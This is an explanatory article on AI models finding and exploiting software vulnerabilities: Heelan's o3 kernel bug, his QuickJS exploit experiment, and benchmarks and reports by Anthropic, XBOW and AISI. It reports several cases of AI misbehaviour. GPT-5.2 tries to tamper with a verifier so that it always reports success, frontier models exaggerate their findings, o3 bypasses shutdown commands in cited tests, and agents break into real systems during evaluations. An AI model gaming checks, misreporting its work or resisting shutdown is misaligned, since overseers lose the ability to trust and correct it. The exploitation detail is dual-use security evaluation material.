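Heelan claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody had publicly discussed a language model finding a flaw that depended on how simultaneous connections share an object before. Press coverage made broader claims. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* called the discovery the first time an AI model had found a security flaw in a complex system like the kernel, and the first case in which an AI found a bug, a human verified it and an official patch followed.

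The second statement is false. In November 2024, Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by its Project Zero and DeepMind teams, had found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The SQLite developers had already fixed it. Mualem (2025), in *Linux Kernel SMB 0-Day Vulnerability CVE-2025-37899 Uncovered Using ChatGPT o3*, made the more careful claim that Heelan's bug was the first Linux kernel zero-day found with a language model. Big Sleep's discovery doesn't contradict that claim, but Heelan never made it.

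Other coverage left Heelan out of the headline. Linuxiac's *ChatGPT’s o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* is typical, though the article credits his account. TWiT, a technology podcast network, told its readers that filtering o3's output still required human expertise. Some Lemmy users made the opposite mistake of giving o3 no credit. One wrote that Heelan had already found the bug and was only testing whether the model could find it too, which is true of the Kerberos bug but not of the new one.

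### Readers concerned with AI risk

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that combined Heelan's work with unrelated shutdown tests by the research group Palisade. The OECD's *OpenAI o3 Model Defies Shutdown Commands and Exposes Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2025), an AI-generated summary, describes a single set of tests by Heelan and Palisade in which o3 bypassed shutdown commands and found the kernel flaw. The entry cites only the shutdown behaviour as its reason for classifying the event as a hazard.

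On Hacker News, martinald called the use of AI to find vulnerabilities the biggest short-term "alignment problem" with language models. He had recently found a serious flaw in an obscure server program with almost no effort, and he worried about all the software that had never been worth an attacker's time. tekacs replied that developers could search their own code the same way, and that the problem wasn't really one of alignment.

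Alignment usually concerns whether an AI system does what its developers or users intend, and o3 did what Heelan asked, so tekacs was right about the terminology. The danger martinald described is misuse. But his worry about neglected software has proved better founded than the reassurance, because finding a flaw helps defenders only if they can also fix it and deliver the fix. Ptacek noted that updating some equipment means driving to it and pressing a button. Aas expected well-resourced projects to remove most of their existing vulnerabilities, perhaps as many as 95%, by the end of 2026. He expected that the vast majority of projects that lack the means or motivation to do so would become "extremely vulnerable".

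Some AI-risk readers took the case as proof that o3 could find zero-days by itself, which overlooks Heelan's part. Formal AI safety assessments seem to have made little use of his post and to have relied more on organised tests. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for instance, the finalist teams together identified 77% of the vulnerabilities planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended systems without human intervention. Heelan's experiment fell far short of that, since it found one flaw, produced no exploit, and relied on a human expert to set up the search and check the results.

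### Later ksmbd flaws and the missing follow-up

Language models have since found more flaws in ksmbd. In 2026, a researcher's team of agents discovered CVE-2026-31432 and CVE-2026-31433. Both let a remote client make ksmbd write past the end of a block of memory, and the attacker does not need an account if the server offers guest access. The researcher considered them ordinary overflows that had only needed focused expert attention. A modified version of the fairly small model Qwen 3.5 27B found them after a couple of days of repeated searching with a verifier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex found them much faster in the same system. The researcher had to keep the verifier out of the agents' control because every frontier model eventually exaggerated its findings when a search went badly.

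Heelan promised a post on how o3 performed across all the ksmbd bugs he had found by hand, and said he would report whether his prompts helped once he had tested them. He also told a commenter that he would include Gemini 2.5 Pro and the latest Claude models in new experiments. As of August 2026, the only newer post on his blog was the January one about exploit generation. His published success rates for o3 are therefore still based on a single bug, and the effect of his prompts is unknown.

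## The 2026 exploit experiment and the argument that exploit writing will be industrialised

In January 2026, Heelan returned to the subject of his two theses, this time with language models writing the exploits. He gave a zero-day to agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and together they wrote more than 40 different exploits. He concluded that the number of tokens a state or group could process would soon limit its hacking more than the number of hackers it employed.

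### The QuickJS experiment

The zero-day was a use-after-free in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. Another of Heelan's agents, also built on Opus 4.5, had found the flaw, so there was no published exploit for the models to reproduce. Each agent received a report of the flaw and a short program that triggered it, and worked in an ordinary Linux environment with debuggers and other standard tools. In *Anamnesis*, the technical write-up accompanying the code, Heelan explains that he gave the models no guidance on exploit techniques or QuickJS's internals because he wanted to measure what they could do by themselves.

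He usually ran ten agents per model on each task and allowed each run 30 million tokens. ASLR was always on, as was a mitigation that stops the processor from running data as code. Heelan then made the tasks harder by adding protections or demanding more from the exploit:

| Task | Main difficulty | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic mitigations only | Solved | Solved |
| 2 | Program locks a table of function addresses after starting | Solved | Solved |
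| 3 | As 2, plus checks on where the program can jump | Solved | Solved |
| 4 | As 3, plus a hardware-protected copy of return addresses | Solved | Solved |
| 5 | As 4, plus a sandbox that blocks new programs, with QuickJS's own file functions removed | Not run | Solved |
| 6 | Exploit must contact a server and save a file from it | Solved | Solved |
| 7 | As 6, but the exploit must adapt to different versions of the software | Failed | Solved |

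In the blog post, Heelan counts six scenarios and writes that Opus solved all but two. *Anamnesis* lists seven, and he never ran Opus on the fifth, because it had struggled with similar tasks. Opus therefore attempted six tasks and failed one. GPT-5.2 looks stronger, but Heelan warned that ten runs per task are too few to rank the models. On the last three tasks, he stopped once one of a model's agents succeeded, so those results show that the model could find a solution but not how often it would.

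The exploits were cheap. A full 30-million-token run with Opus cost about $30, and the agents solved most tasks in under an hour. The fastest exploit took about 30 minutes and 6 million tokens. For task 5, the hardest, Heelan doubled the token limit and raised GPT-5.2's reasoning setting. The successful agent used 50 million tokens, took just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan put the true cost nearer $150 because he was running four agents in parallel. He had never seen the agent's approach written down, though he suspected some professionals already knew it.

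These tasks go well beyond what Gollum could handle, since Gollum needed a predictable heap and a ready-made way around ASLR. But QuickJS is an easy target by current standards. Heelan noted that it has roughly a tenth as much code as the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox and is simpler by at least as much. The agents also found no new, general way to defeat any mitigation. They used known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do, but combined them in new ways. All the exploits start from one vulnerability, which gave an attacker unusually good control over memory, so the results, like the o3 success rate, may not carry over to less convenient flaws.

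### How the agents knew they had succeeded

Heelan had checked every o3 report himself, but in the 2026 experiment a program did the checking. He thought this verifier was possibly the most important part of the system, because a model that is only asked for a difficult exploit will return a lot of nonsense.

Exploits are easy to check because they let someone do something the software normally prevents. When the goal was to open a command shell, for instance, the verifier ran the exploit and then sent the shell a command to connect to a waiting program. QuickJS could not normally make network connections or start other programs, so a connection showed that the exploit had worked. An agent could use the verifier while writing an exploit, and Heelan's system could run the verifier again on the final answer and send any failure back to the agent. In one run, GPT-5.2 tried to tamper with a verifier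 to make it always report success.

### From hackers to tokens

Heelan uses "industrialisation" to mean that the number of tokens an organisation can use on a task limits how much of it the organisation can do. He gives two conditions for this. First, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which requires a suitable environment, the right tools and a model good enough to make progress as it uses more tokens. Second, there must be a fast, accurate verifier that needs no human.

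Exploit writing meets both conditions unusually well. An attacker can let agents crash a private copy of the target software any number of times without the target noticing, and keep whatever passes the verifier. Heelan found that using more tokens let him keep solving harder tasks until his budget became the limit. He also cited OpenAI's Aardvark project, which had reported finding more and better vulnerabilities as it used more tokens.

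His own results support this less fully than he suggests. Opus failed task 7 in ten runs with up to 30 million tokens each, while GPT-5.2 solved it under the same limit. For the hardest task, Heelan raised the budget but also chose the model he thought was better. More tokens evidently help only once a model is good enough for the task. Heelan includes this "baseline capability" in his first condition, but it means two organisations with equal budgets can get very different results if only one has access to the best model.

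He was less confident about the rest of a cyberattack. After breaking in, an attacker has to move between machines, keep access and steal data without the defenders noticing. An agent can't work all this out in advance on a private copy, because it has to explore the real network, where one wrong action can get it detected and thrown out, and may end the whole operation. Heelan thought he could learn little about such work from his experiment, because an attacker can't simply spend more money to get more attempts. He still expected models to manage some of it eventually, and noted that Anthropic had already caught a Chinese hacking team using its models to orchestrate attacks.

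As an early sign, he suggested watching site reliability engineering (SRE), the job of keeping large online services running. Like an intruder, an SRE agent works on a live system where some mistakes, such as deleting the main database, are irreversible. Heelan reasoned that if companies successfully sold SRE agents built on general-purpose models, the same models could probably do much of an intruder's work too. In January he knew of no company that had fully automated SRE.

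The comparison is useful but imperfect. An SRE agent has permission to use the system and colleagues who want it to succeed, while an intruder has to hide. A model could therefore be good at SRE and still get caught quickly in someone else's network. The adoption of SRE agents could also be a late sign of what attackers can do, since a company may refuse to give a capable agent control of its systems for legal or commercial reasons that wouldn't stop an attacker.

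### Exploits for Chrome and other hard targets

Heelan wanted to see how agents would do against a much larger program, such as Firefox or V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known V8 flaws, with V8's normal protections switched on. The agents received the source code and the official fix for each flaw, so the test did not measure whether they could find vulnerabilities. Each model had three attempts per flaw, with up to 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The verifier used new random values for every check, so an agent could not pass by printing an answer it had seen before.

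The table gives the results for four of the models in the main test, out of 41 flaws:

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8 | Ran code of its choice | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | $28 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, was the only model to run its own code in this test. GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when the researchers ran it in OpenAI's own coding tool. At $204 an attempt, three attempts at each of the 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw that Mythos Preview exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these flaws, so Mythos Preview's exploits would cost much less than the reward, even counting failed attempts.

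Extra tokens stopped helping the other models once they stalled, often well before they had used all their turns. Lee and Brumley therefore doubted that a larger turn budget would help these models. On this benchmark, the choice of model mattered far more than the budget.

The gap was smaller on *ExploitGym*, a 2026 benchmark of 898 real vulnerabilities that also covers ordinary programs and the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of them (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (about 13%). The main tests ran with the models' safeguards disabled, so an ordinary customer might have done worse. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and still concluded that Mythos Preview was a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws. The two models had looked similar on several earlier tests because both scored close to the maximum.

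An exploit for V8 alone does not give an attacker control of the computer, because Chrome also confines the part of the browser that displays web pages. Taking control requires a chain of several exploits. The security company XBOW built one in August 2026, using flaws in three parts of Chrome. Dolan-Gavitt reported in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (2026) that the work took six days and about $40,000 in charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He estimated that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. Google paid XBOW $250,000. It has since fixed all three flaws, according to *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026), from the security news site The Hacker News.

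XBOW's chain is strong evidence that tokens can replace a lot of skilled work, but XBOW's researchers still divided the problem into parallel searches, chose the targets, challenged the agents' results and decided which pieces to join. The $40,000 does not include their time. The work was not yet industrialised by Heelan's definition, because the agents needed human help. It looks more like his 2025 picture of experts becoming much more productive.

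In October 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* described five attacks that an unreleased research model built, apparently with less help, against Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux. The Chrome attack combined four flaws to run code on the computer, outside the browser's protections, after a single visit to a web page. The Linux attack took full control of a server over the network without a login, provided the server used a particular networking feature. The others achieved less. For example, the Windows attack only crashed a server, and the Android attack required physical access to the phone.

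The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also sent Google 62 Chrome flaws, all rated high or critical and all fixed. Anthropic wrote that the attacks took "little human involvement" after the first prompt, but it did not break down what people did at each step. Those details matter a great deal for Heelan's forecast, because one person can start hundreds of agents, but human labour still limits the work if each agent needs rescuing.

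Attackers don't always need new flaws, either. Once a maintainer publishes a fix, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then target machines that haven't installed the fix. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, without access to the source code, had turned 21 Windows kernel fixes into eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Anthropic's public models could also build exploits when the company turned their safeguards off, but fewer. So for now, a large budget may not be enough for an attacker who can only use public models with their safeguards on.

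### What more tokens buy

In March 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, for which researchers from AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far more tokens than cyber tests usually allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens than older ones. Even at the 50-million limit, the average run cost only about $10.

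The returns diminish, however. Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. At the price Heelan paid for Opus, that would cost about $1,250. A government or a large criminal group could afford this, but a further 25-fold increase would raise the cost to over $30,000.

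Spending more on every run is also not always the best strategy. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that work. This figure falls at first as larger budgets let more runs finish, then rises as tokens go to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. Once it starts rising, an organisation would do better to start again with a new agent or a better model.

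AISI's later results also support Heelan's emphasis on verifiers. In *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, extra tokens helped most when agents could check their own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. On a set of healthcare questions, where agents couldn't check their work, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. On security tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens let the best models reliably complete tasks that take a skilled human roughly 14 hours, up from roughly 2.

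### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests whether agents can carry out a whole attack inside a network. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. None of the models it tested could finish the simulation with a budget below 30 million tokens. In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

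This is faster progress than Heelan's caution might suggest, and tokens clearly helped. But the simulations leave out what made him cautious. The agents start with access to the network, and AISI notes that there are no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent can therefore fail in four of ten attempts and lose only tokens, while the first failure in a defended network might alert the victim and end the operation.

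Agents have also broken into real systems by accident during testing, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes, but these incidents are poor evidence of whether an agent could stay hidden for weeks from people looking for it.

### Heelan's requests to labs and institutes

Heelan thought that nobody knew clearly what current models could do. Labs mostly tested them on old vulnerabilities, artificial programs and capture-the-flag puzzles, which are hacking exercises with a planted secret to find. He urged labs to attack real, hard targets with zero-days and to publish how many tokens they used and how many exploits they got. He would accept zero exploits if the token count was very large, because failure after a few short attempts is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could achieve.

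Anthropic has since done much of the testing Heelan wanted. It reported that in February 2026 Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. Heelan had also asked for tests of exploitation, and two months later Mythos Preview exploited zero-days in every major operating system and browser when told to. Anthropic could describe few of them at the time because over 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found still had no fix. The October report then gave detailed accounts of complete attacks, and outsiders could confirm many of the fixes.

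Cost reporting has improved less evenly. XBOW and *ExploitBench* gave prices from which readers can roughly estimate the cost of an exploit. In March 2026, AISI wrote that some organisations had begun to publish the token and time limits of their tests but that the practice was "not yet consistent". Token counts alone would not settle Heelan's forecast, because readers also need to know how many hours people spent choosing targets and correcting the agents to tell whether tokens have replaced hackers. Neither XBOW nor Anthropic has given that figure.

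Heelan also asked government institutes to find gaps in the labs' testing and help fill them. He was "almost certain" that an agent built on either of the two models he tested could produce working exploits for a huge number of routers, internet-connected cameras and similar devices in less than a week, and he wanted somebody to test this directly. AISI has filled one gap by showing how much tests with small token budgets understate what models can do. But it measured this on capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks, which Heelan considered poor guides to how well models can exploit zero-days in real, hard targets.
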